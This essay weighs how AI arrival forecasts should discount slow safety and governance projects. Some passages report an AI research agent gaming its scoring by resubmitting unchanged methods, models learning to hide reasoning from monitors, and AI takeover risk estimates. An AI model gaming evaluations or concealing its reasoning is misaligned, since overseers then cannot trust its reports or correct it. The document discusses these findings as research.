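Even when technical work is useful early, it may not stay useful for long, because it loses value as models change. When interpretability researchers moved from images to language, a few of their findings carried over, but they needed new tools for most of what they encountered. Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, may also be becoming less useful as a safety method. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of the company's newest model was harder to monitor than that of the previous model.

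Suppose, for illustration, that a safety test keeps 70 per cent of its value from one generation of models to the next, and a company releases two generations a year. After one year the test has 49 per cent of its original value, and after three years about 12 per cent. A funder should therefore ask who will maintain a test as well as who will build it, because what looks like a single grant may be a permanent expense.

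Foundational technical work may stay useful for longer than work on narrow problems. Learning from human feedback carried over from simulated robots to chatbots because it relied on few assumptions about the system being trained. A filter that blocks one way of getting around a chatbot's safeguards is useful until users find another. Technical work that produces results quickly therefore often loses its value sooner, though this matters less if advanced AI is close.

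### What happens if AI does the research?

Technical safety work may pay off sooner if AI systems take over some of the research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that repairs safety failures with very little human help. The following month, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers was holding back alignment. They reported that their agents did better than people on one open problem, training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one.

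The most detailed evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), and set five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to work on each. Each copy surveyed the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then used the method to train a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored the trained model. The copies read one another's results and tried again, repeating the process for up to 48 hours.

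For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

The team combined three to five benchmarks for each failure using a geometric mean, which is zero if any of the shares is zero, so a method could not make up for failing one benchmark by excelling on the others. The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, and kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from Claude.

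The best methods closed from 26 per cent of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96 per cent (for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on the hidden benchmark, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For power seeking, 95 per cent of Claude's proposals involved training the model on preferences between answers, an approach that developed from the 2017 work on human feedback.

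For comparison, 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years in the field, each had up to eight hours and submitted 30 ideas in total, covering seven of the failures. The automated team overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it somewhat.

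The summary in Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* makes the contrast look starker, with automated researchers closing 85 per cent of the deception gap and human researchers 20 per cent. The paper's deception chart compares the average of the best automated ideas with the average human idea. The best human idea, however, closed more than half of the gap.

A smaller experiment came closer to real practice. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65 per cent of the gap. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. If results like this hold up outside Anthropic, which sells these models, fixing a known fault could take only days.

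But the faults have to be known. Claude had benchmarks to aim at, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to research where success is hard to measure. The Alignment Research Center posed one such problem in 2021: how to get a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. Researchers can't solve that through 150 quick attempts without a way to tell which ones worked. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, so each attempt to fix them would take much longer.

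The team also caught Claude cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but a system trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

A little arithmetic shows what automation can do for a payoff lag. Let R be the years of research, A the years that everything else takes, and k the factor by which AI speeds up the research:

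lag = R ÷ k + A

If a method takes three years to research and another two to validate and adopt, making the research ten times faster cuts the lag from 5 years to 2.3. Even faster research can't cut it below two years unless developers also validate and adopt methods more quickly.

Even if safety research starts to pay off sooner in calendar time, it could still fall further behind research on making models more capable. AI systems can speed up both, and feedback is easier to get in capability research. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability.

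### Can governance work speed up in the same way?

The formula gives a smaller gain for governance. A law that takes one year to prepare and four years to pass and enforce would still take 4.1 years if the same tenfold speed-up applied only to preparation. Segerie says, "We can automate the research, but not the consensus." AI can draft clauses, compare statutes and summarise evidence, but these tasks were rarely the slow part.

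AI sped up the reading in a dispute between Segerie and a commenter on his post, but they still had to argue about what counted as discussing risks to human survival. Segerie's team had searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI for certain terms and concluded that hardly any discussed such risks. The commenter had a Claude model read every submission and found that 7 per cent raised loss of control over AI or something similar. Segerie checked with another model and replied that fewer than 1 per cent mentioned extinction or human disempowerment.

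Some of the waiting in governance is also deliberate. Consultation periods and parliamentary votes give the people a law would burden a chance to object. A government that skipped these steps because its draft was ready would lose some of the legitimacy that makes a law last. But automated research could save a good deal of time where preparation is slow, as it was for the AI Act's high-risk duties, where regulators spent years working out technical standards.

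### Rules need methods, and methods need rules

Those standards are one case of a wider problem. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the technology available at the time, and found that several relied on tools nobody had built yet. The AI Act required developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art tools, but for many risks no evaluations existed. Developers also had to notify the authorities about models trained with more than a set amount of computation, but there was no way to check whether somebody was secretly training one. Some of these gaps have narrowed since 2024. Amodei saw the same difficulty with interpretability, and opposed making it compulsory because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do. He preferred requiring them to disclose their safety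 practices, including any use of interpretability.

However, a legislature can act before a test is finished. It can set a general duty and leave an agency to work out the details while researchers build the test the agency will need. If the law takes four years and the test takes three, doing both at once takes four years instead of seven. But if the test isn't ready in time, companies may satisfy the law with paperwork.

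Technical safety work also depends on governance, most visibly when a method requires a company to give something up. Monitoring a model's reasoning works only while that reasoning stays readable and reasonably honest. If a company trains the model to produce reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to hide the thoughts its supervisors most need to see. Segerie notes that Anthropic has admitted to accidentally training models this way more than once.

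A company might also choose a more efficient design that hides more of its model's reasoning. Several safety experts feared that OpenAI had set this precedent with its latest model, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). They were less worried about that model than about competitors taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable. No laboratory can secure this through research alone, because each gains from the efficient design if the others hold back. In this case, a rule would protect the value of existing technical work.

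### Is political will the real bottleneck?

Segerie goes further and argues that the world lacks political will much more than research. Companies already know of cheap precautions that they don't take. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35 per cent, to Anthropic. No country requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders for dangerous sequences, though experts have long recommended it. Segerie also cites Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who has spoken of about 40 fairly easy measures that would remove much of the risk if companies had the time and were willing to take them.

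Commenters questioned whether these measures would be enough. One recalled that Shlegeris had meant AI near human level, not systems far beyond it. Another, Jonas, pointed out that AI that keeps learning after its release could make many current tests ineffective, so campaigning for those tests might do harm. Segerie conceded that today's methods may not work on far more capable systems. But he thought people would notice the methods failing only by using them, and that companies would not volunteer the evidence unless the law required it.

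He also relied on estimates by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who first put the risk of AI takeover at about 45 per cent with roughly today's level of effort and 7 per cent with a strong, enforced international agreement that slows AI down. Greenblatt later said he expected a significantly smaller reduction, and Segerie changed the second figure to 19 per cent, on the assumption that governments carry out the agreement almost perfectly. The difference is still large, but part of it comes from the extra time that technical researchers would have under the agreement, so it doesn't show that political will matters more than research.

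The argument for governance work is strongest where safety methods already work but companies don't use them. Another technical paper adds little in that case, while pressure on companies could reduce risk in the next few model generations. The argument is much weaker for AI that would defeat those methods, because even a government determined to act would need something effective to require. Effective methods and pressure to use them can both be in short supply, and which shortage is more urgent depends on how capable the AI systems in question are.

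Research can also create political will. Segerie uses one technical paper, a set of experiments on misaligned behaviour by AI agents, in most of his presentations to policymakers, and he wants more research of that kind. A professional policy advocate added in the comments that studies of which messages persuade which audiences make every hour of advocacy more effective. Segerie also cites staffing figures for American AI governance, about 203 full-time researchers to 56 advocates. These figures support moving people from writing policy papers to meeting legislators, but they don't show whether engineers should leave technical safety work for governance.

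## How much should a benefit be discounted because it may come too late?

If a project can reduce risk only before transformative AI arrives, its value falls in proportion to the chance that it arrives before the project finishes. A project with a one-in-five chance of finishing too late keeps four-fifths of its value. The discount depends heavily on whose forecast is used, and it should be smaller for the many projects that are still worth something when they finish late.

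### Discounting for time and discounting for risk

Economists usually give a future benefit less weight than the same benefit today. Their most disputed reason is pure time preference, which discounts a benefit merely because it comes later. At a pure time preference of 2 per cent a year, a safety rule that prevents an accident in 2038 counts for about 18 per cent less than one that prevents an equally bad accident in 2028. Many philosophers think that the date of a harm, like its location, has no moral importance in itself. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician who founded much of the economic theory of saving, called such discounting ethically indefensible in 1928.

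Defenders of time preference reply that people may owe more to those alive today than to strangers born centuries later, and that without it each generation might have to save nearly everything for its descendants. Both replies are about distant generations, so they have little bearing on a delay of five or ten years, when most of the people affected are already alive.

Discounting for the chance that a benefit never comes is much less controversial. Someone who cares equally about the two accidents should still spend less on the 2038 rule if something may make it useless before then. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, discounted future welfare by only 0.1 per cent a year, to allow for the possibility that humanity dies out.

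Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a model that discounts for nothing else. It gives every century of human existence the same value v and assumes a constant risk r of extinction in each century. The expected value of the future is then

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

Later centuries count for less only because humanity is less likely to reach them. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent a century, the whole future is worth as much as four centuries that humanity is certain to reach, and if the risk is 0.1 per cent, it is worth nearly a thousand.

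The arrival of transformative AI might go well and leave billions of people better off, whereas extinction would remove everyone who could have benefited. If it did go well, a law due to take effect the following year would come too late to help, but the people it was meant to protect would be fine. So a discount for arrival applies to the usefulness of particular projects, not to how much future people matter.

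For work on AI risk, the philosophical dispute makes little practical difference. At 2 per cent a year, pure time preference takes about 15 per cent off a benefit that moves from January 2029 to January 2037. On one prominent forecast, the chance of arrival takes off two-thirds. (Some slow projects also grow while they wait, as invested money does, which can offset part of the discount.)

### The basic rule

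Let B be the good a project does if it pays off before arrival, and L its payoff lag in years. S(L) is the survival probability, the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived after L years. If the project is worthless when late, it is worth B with probability S(L) and nothing otherwise, so

expected value = B × S(L)

A slow project beats a fast one when

B(slow) × S(slow lag) > B(fast) × S(fast lag)

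Rearranging gives the break-even ratio, which is how many times as much good the slow project must do:

B(slow) ÷ B(fast) > S(fast lag) ÷ S(slow lag)

If the survival probability is 80 per cent after two years and 40 per cent after eight, an eight-year project has to do more than twice as much good as a two-year project to be the better choice.

The ratio depends only on the chance that AI arrives between the two payoff dates, because earlier arrival wastes both projects and later arrival wastes neither. A forecaster who decides that AI is much more likely to arrive in the next six months, but doesn't otherwise change their view, therefore has no new reason to prefer a two-year project to an eight-year one, because both have lost the same proportion of their value. The forecaster does have a reason to look for work that would help next month.

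B depends on several things, including how large the risk is and how valuable a future the project protects. People disagree widely about the value of that future. In Thorstad's simplest model, reducing this century's extinction risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether the risk was high or low, and never more than one additional century. Others think the stakes are vastly greater. But when two projects reduce the same risk, the value of the future multiplies both benefits and cancels out of the ratio, so a funder can choose between them without settling that disagreement.

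### Kokotajlo's distribution and Ord's book

Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, and has long expected advanced AI sooner than most forecasters. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord split Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast by American presidential term. On that forecast, the chance of advanced AI arriving was 28 per cent in the current term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24 per cent in later terms.

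| Payoff date | Chance of arrival in the term ending then | Survival probability | Benefit needed to match a January 2029 payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 28% | 72% | 1 |
| January 2033 | 35% | 37% | 1.9 times |
| January 2037 | 13% | 24% | 3 times |

Compared with work that pays off in January 2029, work that pays off in January 2033 therefore has to be about 1.9 times as valuable, and work that pays off in January 2037 three times as valuable. These requirements are substantial, but a good project might meet them. Ord points out that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should still choose it about half the time after taking AI timelines into account.

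Ord applied the same reasoning to his own work. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan it, get a contract, write it and publish it, and at least another year for readers to act on it. After *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, he thought there was no time for another. He later decided he had given this argument too much weight. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book would keep 80 per cent of the value it would have if AI were no concern. To be equally worthwhile, it would have to be only 1.25 times as good as something that had its impact immediately.

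On Kokotajlo's distribution, the same five-year book would lose about half its value, so it would have to be twice as good as Ord's next-best option to be worth writing. The two forecasts differ substantially, but the difference might not change what Ord should do. If the book is three times as valuable as that option before the discount, he should write it on either forecast.

### Uncertain lags, early benefits and late benefits

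Nobody knows a project's lag in advance. The remedy is to find the survival probability for each possible lag and average them, weighting each by how likely that lag is. Suppose a bill has a 40 per cent chance of taking effect in January 2029, a 30 per cent chance of taking effect in January 2033 and a 30 per cent chance of never passing. On Kokotajlo's distribution, its expected value is

B × (0.4 × 72% + 0.3 × 37% + 0.3 × 0%) ≈ 40% of B

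The last term covers the risk of political failure, because a bill that never passes has no chance of helping.

The formula assumes that the lag doesn't depend on when AI arrives, which is doubtful. If AI arrives early because it has become very good at research, safety research will probably have sped up too, and more of it will finish in time than the formula predicts. Rapid progress might also frighten legislators into acting sooner. A funder who has considered these links can directly estimate how likely the project is to finish before AI arrives, instead of combining separate forecasts of the lag and the arrival date.

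Some projects start helping before they are complete. Suppose a law delivers a fifth of its benefit in January 2029, because companies start preparing once it passes, and the rest in January 2033. Its expected value is 0.2 × 72% + 0.8 × 37%, or 44 per cent of the full benefit. If all the benefit arrived in 2033, the expected value would be 37 per cent. A grantmaker could therefore improve a slow project by asking for something useful along the way, such as a draft standard that companies can try out before it becomes compulsory.

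Other projects keep part of their value if they finish after arrival. If a late project is worth a fraction c of what it would have been worth on time, the rule becomes

expected value = B × [S(L) + c × (1 − S(L))]

If c is 30 per cent for both projects, the hurdle for a January 2037 payoff falls from 3 to about 1.7. Rules meant to prevent an AI-assisted coup might have a high c, while a method for stopping the first dangerous system from seizing control has a c close to zero. A law that would get in the way has a negative c. If c is minus 10 per cent, the 2037 hurdle rises to about 4.2.

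The basic rule is too generous to fast work that soon goes out of date. If a project must be in working order when AI arrives, and it stays useful for D years, it succeeds only if arrival falls within those years:

expected value = B × [S(L) − S(L + D)]

Suppose a safety test is ready in January 2029 and obsolete by January 2033, while a law takes effect in January 2033 and lasts. Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 72 per cent chance of arrival after January 2029 and a 37 per cent chance of arrival after January 2033. The test therefore has a 35 per cent chance of being in use at arrival, and the law has a 37 per cent chance. The law comes out slightly ahead even though it takes four years longer and does no more good. This comparison undervalues a test that also prevents harm from weaker models along the way, and renewing the test would restore its advantage. But a funder who compares only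 the lags will miss the risk that the test becomes obsolete before arrival.

### Why the discount rate falls with time

The hazard rate is the yearly rate at which arrival occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. If it has a constant value h, the survival probability is

S(L) = e^(−h × L)

where e is about 2.718. But nobody knows the hazard rate. Suppose a funder thinks it is equally likely to be 20 per cent a year or 3 per cent a year. The obvious shortcut is to use the average, 11.5 per cent, which gives a survival probability of 10 per cent after twenty years. This is far too low. The funder should work out the survival probability for each rate and then average those.

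| Years | Survival if the rate is 20% | Survival if the rate is 3% | Average survival | Constant rate that gives this average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 86% | 61% | About 10% |
| 10 | 14% | 74% | 44% | About 8% |
| 20 | 2% | 55% | 28% | About 6% |

The effective rate falls because each year without transformative AI is evidence against the high rate. The funder began at even odds between the two rates. After ten such years, the funder should be about 85 per cent confident in the low rate and expect a hazard of 5.6 per cent over the following year. After twenty years, the expected hazard would be about 3.5 per cent.

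The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument in 1998 about the interest rates used to value distant environmental damage. He concluded that the far future should be discounted at the lowest rate that might be right, because scenarios with higher rates add almost nothing to the average present value of effects that far away.

His result requires the uncertainty to last. In the example, the hazard rate is fixed, but the funder doesn't know whether it is 20 or 3 per cent. If chance instead picked one of those rates afresh every year, the funder would learn nothing about next year's risk from surviving this year, and the chance of surviving twenty years would be about 11 per cent instead of 28. Lasting uncertainty seems more realistic for AI, because the main disagreement is over whether current methods will soon lead to transformative AI, and the answer to that won't change from year to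 year.

In real forecasts, the hazard rate varies in a more complicated way, because AI first has to get good enough. Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution implies a rate of about 12 per cent a year in the current presidential term, 17 per cent in the next and 11 per cent in the one after. From then until the middle of the century, it averages no more than about 6 per cent. So on his view, a year's delay reduces the expected benefit most from 2029 to 2033, when a major law begun today might take effect. If a project isn't due until 2037, spending another year to do it properly reduces its expected benefit relatively little.

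### What the latest forecasts predict

Forecasters give dates for very different events, so each date needs a definition of its event. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) mainly concerns the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. They use a separate term, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", for a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution Ord used is for this second event, which is closer to transformative AI.

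In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecast dates only slightly earlier (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They clarified that their forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. Halstead put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60 per cent by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. These figures were lower than his model's 70 and nearly 90 per cent, which he thought too confident.

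The group changed its forecasts sharply in November, after METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo had given this a 50 per cent chance before 2029. The group now puts the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

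The evidence behind this change is hard to check. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Even sympathetic readers disagree about how large the change should be. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees with its direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and thinks a good plan has to work whether or not the crucial events happen that year.

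In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam is much more sceptical. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that records from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than forecasters had projected. If he is right, METR's estimate may be accurate for well-specified tests but a poor guide to when AI can do research without people.

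Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has forecasts for two further events. In late October 2026, its median date for the first "weakly general" AI system was September 2027, nearly ten months earlier than in June. Its median for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a quarter of the probability before late March 2028 and a quarter after October 2036. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the second question on the forecasting site Manifold, counts a system as general only if, among other things, that single system can reliably pass a two-hour conversation test against judges trying to expose it.

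A panel of experts gives far later dates for a more demanding event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the event is commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100. If that happens, the expert's median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, give a median of 2047.

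Multiplying each figure by 80 per cent to account for the condition puts the experts' probability of such AI at roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and only 40 per cent by 2050, so their unconditional median is later than 2050.

The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, and its forecasts are probably too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while experts did better but were still too slow. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, for example, experts expected the longest software task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. This is a good reason to move the panel's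 dates earlier, though progress on software tasks may not be strong evidence about progress in every other office job.

### One year or eight?

Suppose a funder must choose between a project that pays off in January 2028, about one year from now, and one that pays off in January 2035, about eight years away. The table gives the break-even ratio under five forecasts. Most of the survival probabilities are interpolated between dates for which the forecasters gave figures, assuming a constant hazard rate.

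| Forecast | Event | Survival to January 2028 | Survival to January 2035 | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 69% | 20% | About 3.4 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 80% | 30% | About 2.7 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | General AI system | 79% | 31% | About 2.5 |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 94% | 62% | About 1.5 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms professionals | 97% | 86% | About 1.1 |

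If the eight-year project would do twice as much good, it is the better choice under Ord's forecast and the expert panel's, but not under the other three. At three times as much good, it is also better under the Metaculus forecast and Kokotajlo's, and at four times it is better under all five. The choice of forecast therefore affects the decision only when the slow project would do between slightly more and about three and a half times as much good. Many real choices probably fall in that range, but a funder who thinks a slow project would do ten times as much good doesn't need to follow the timelines debate very closely.

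The November update from Lifland and colleagues could count more heavily against the slow project. It gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance of reaching 2028 without Top-Expert-Dominating AI. If the overall chance of reaching January 2035 without it is 10 per cent, which is a guess, the break-even ratio is between 3.5 and 6.5. A funder who believed the 35 per cent estimate, which produces the lower ratio, should also doubt the one-year project, because AI would be more likely to arrive before either project had paid off.

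Most funders will not want to rely entirely on one forecaster, and Ord thinks they shouldn't. The way to combine forecasts is to average the survival probabilities, as in Weitzman's argument. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to Metaculus and the expert panel, and for now treats them as forecasts of the same event. The average survival probability is 88 per cent to January 2028 and about 58 per cent to January 2035, a ratio of 1.5. Averaging the two forecasts' ratios instead would give 1.8. Uncertainty favours the slow project here because the panel was right in most of the scenarios where the project has time to work.

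But these forecasts are of different events, and which event matters depends on the project. A person training to do alignment research might have little left to contribute once AI does such research better, so the relevant date for that plan is the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher. A law that makes companies report dangerous incidents could keep working long after that, as long as people still control the companies and the courts. Metaculus users expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after the first weakly general one, with a range of roughly 8 to 117 months. Adding that median gap to the median date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence at around the start of 2030. A law that takes effect in January 2029 would therefore come more than a year after the forecast date for weakly general AI and about a year before the one for superintelligence.

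## Which arrival dates are most worth planning for?

People who can already do useful work on AI risk should probably plan for a somewhat earlier arrival than they expect. The case for this is much weaker for students and funders, and planning for an earlier date may be a mistake for people who mainly want to improve the world after arrival.

The discount formula assumed that a project finished in time does the same amount of good, B, whenever AI arrives. To choose between dates, a planner also has to count leverage, which can differ greatly from one date to another:

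worth of planning for a date = chance of arrival then × leverage if arrival falls then

Suppose an analyst puts a 20 per cent chance on arrival before 2030 and a 50 per cent chance on arrival during the 2030s. If her work would do three times as much good in the early case, planning for early arrival has the higher expected value (0.2 × 3 = 0.6, compared with 0.5 × 1 = 0.5). Planning for the 2030s would be better only if her work would do less than 2.5 times as much good in the early case.

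Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists the main arguments about this multiplier, which he says people have discussed far less than the forecasts. Several of these arguments apply only to some people.

### The case for early dates

If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each will have contributed a larger share of the total effort. How much this matters depends on how quickly the returns to extra effort fall. A common rough assumption is that every doubling of total effort reduces the risk by the same amount, which makes the value of a small contribution proportional to its share of the total. If the field grows by 20 per cent a year, it will be about five times as large in nine years, and someone who contributes the same amount then will reduce the risk by about a fifth as much.

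But many people in the field are junior, as Delaney notes, and their influence is rising steeply. If a new policy analyst becomes ten times as influential over nine years while the field's total effort grows fivefold, her share of that effort will double. So the neglect of early dates is a reason for established people to plan for them, but not for beginners whose influence will grow faster than the field.

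Conditions are also easier to predict if AI arrives early. If it arrives in 2028, today's leading companies and countries will probably still lead, and the technology will be similar. In Ord's sketch of 2035, a bubble has burst and different companies lead, China may be ahead on chips, and unemployment may be in double digits. Today's language models did not exist nine years before he wrote it. This uncertainty is a serious problem for drafting detailed rules for the AI of 2035. It is less of a problem for training officials or building a competent regulator, because they can respond to whatever happens.

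Early arrival is probably more dangerous too, because companies and governments will have had less time to prepare. Delaney points out that if you think catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of the remaining risk may come from unusually early dates. Here is an invented example:

| Arrival | Chance of arrival | Risk of catastrophe if AI arrives then | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
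| Before 2029 | 25% | 30% | 7.5 points |
| 2029–2036 | 35% | 10% | 3.5 points |
| After 2036 | 40% | 5% | 2 points |

The earliest period has a quarter of the probability but more than half of the risk. However, you can't judge from the size of a risk how much of it anyone can remove.

Finally, it is easier to switch from planning for early dates to planning for late ones than the reverse. People who prepared for early arrival can make new plans if transformative AI still looks distant in 2030, but people who prepared for 2040 can't if it arrives in 2028. Work for early dates has to happen now, whereas some work for late dates can wait.

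### The case for late dates

Delaney makes an exception to this last argument for slow work that "cannot be speedrun at the end" because its stages must follow one another or because it depends on years of growth. He gives community building as an example, and some international agreements may be another.

A movement that grows by 20 per cent a year will be about 6.2 times its original size after ten years, but only 2.5 times if its founders wait five of those years to start. Extra money may help a little, but it can't easily replace five years of people recruiting and training one another. The argument from switching therefore works for research that a larger team could do faster, but not for much of what a treaty campaign or a new profession needs.

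Switching has another drawback. Ord worries that if many years pass without transformative AI, politicians may dismiss people who warned that it was close. Those people would then begin their long-term plans with less credibility than they have now.

Political change is another possible reason to plan for late dates. Delaney suggests that the Trump administration may be unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety regulation, and the next president takes office in January 2029. This is a reasonable argument about federal law, but it is weaker elsewhere. California and New York both passed their laws during this administration. Greenblatt, whose reply to Ord is discussed below, also points to the groups that helped defeat a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, despite heavy spending by large technology companies. So a hostile federal government may be a better reason to work on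 state laws than to plan for a later date. The next president may also be no more sympathetic.

People who think the risk is so high that survival is likely only if AI arrives late may want to plan for late dates, when their work has a chance of succeeding. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs", a card-game phrase for playing as if the cards you need will come.

This seems to contradict the argument that the most dangerous dates deserve the most attention. But both arguments can follow from the same model, which Delaney mentions. It assumes that the chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve:

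p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here x stands for how favourable conditions are, including how much effort people have made, and p is the chance of success. A small increase in x raises p in proportion to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds but only about 0.05 when p is 5 or 95 per cent. The same increase in x therefore raises the chance of success roughly five times as much at even odds as at either of those extremes.

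On this model, someone who thinks humanity has a 50 per cent chance of a good outcome if AI arrives early and a 95 per cent chance if it arrives late should concentrate on early dates. If they thought the chances were 5 per cent and 50 per cent, they should concentrate on late ones. People who disagree in this way about the level of risk could use the model to choose which dates to prefer once they had settled that disagreement. But it is only a model, and getting a careless company to take a cheap precaution might do a lot of good even when the overall odds are terrible.

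Delaney finds the arguments hard to weigh against each other but thinks the case for early dates is a bit stronger. He tentatively suggests focusing on roughly the 30th-percentile date, by which a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will have arrived. That date is early 2029 in Kokotajlo's forecast and about 2033 in Ord's. A law that takes five years would be too late for the first date but in time for the second, so people who accept Delaney's advice still have to decide whose forecast to use.

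### Forethought's three scenarios

Delaney's last argument for late dates is that the best futures may be easier to reach when society has had longer to prepare. MacAskill and Taylor tried to estimate this effect in their January 2026 note for Forethought. They compared three dates for the full automation of AI research and development:

- **By the end of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies probably gets there first, and better software drives very fast progress afterwards. Governments have made little use of AI, and no binding international agreement on transformative AI exists. People working on safety have plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it well.
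- **By the end of 2035.** The United States is probably still ahead, but China could be, and new companies or a government project may have replaced today's leaders. Society has had about a decade to get used to AI at today's level or better. Progress after automation is probably slower.
- **By the end of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. AI is already part of most of the economy, and safety researchers have had about twenty more years to learn. Progress after automation is slower still, which may give people time to put large numbers of human-level AI systems to work on safety.

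According to the note, progress is likely to be slower in the later scenarios because whatever makes AI research hard to automate probably also makes further improvements hard to find. Slower progress gives institutions more warning and more time to react.

MacAskill and Taylor then give a formula for each of their two kinds of work. For preventing an AI takeover, it is:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

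For improving the future that follows if there is no takeover, it is:

trajectory impact = improvement in the future × chance of avoiding a takeover

Avoiding an AI takeover is worth less if a dictator or a war would probably ruin the future anyway, but people who compare arrival dates often look only at how much they could reduce the risk of takeover. To compare the dates, each author estimated the chance of avoiding four other kinds of failure. Each figure assumes that AI has not taken over and that none of the failures in the rows above it has happened.

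| Estimated chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly everything by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or a pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
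| Avoiding failures of moral reflection and of bargaining between values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| All four, as given in the note | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

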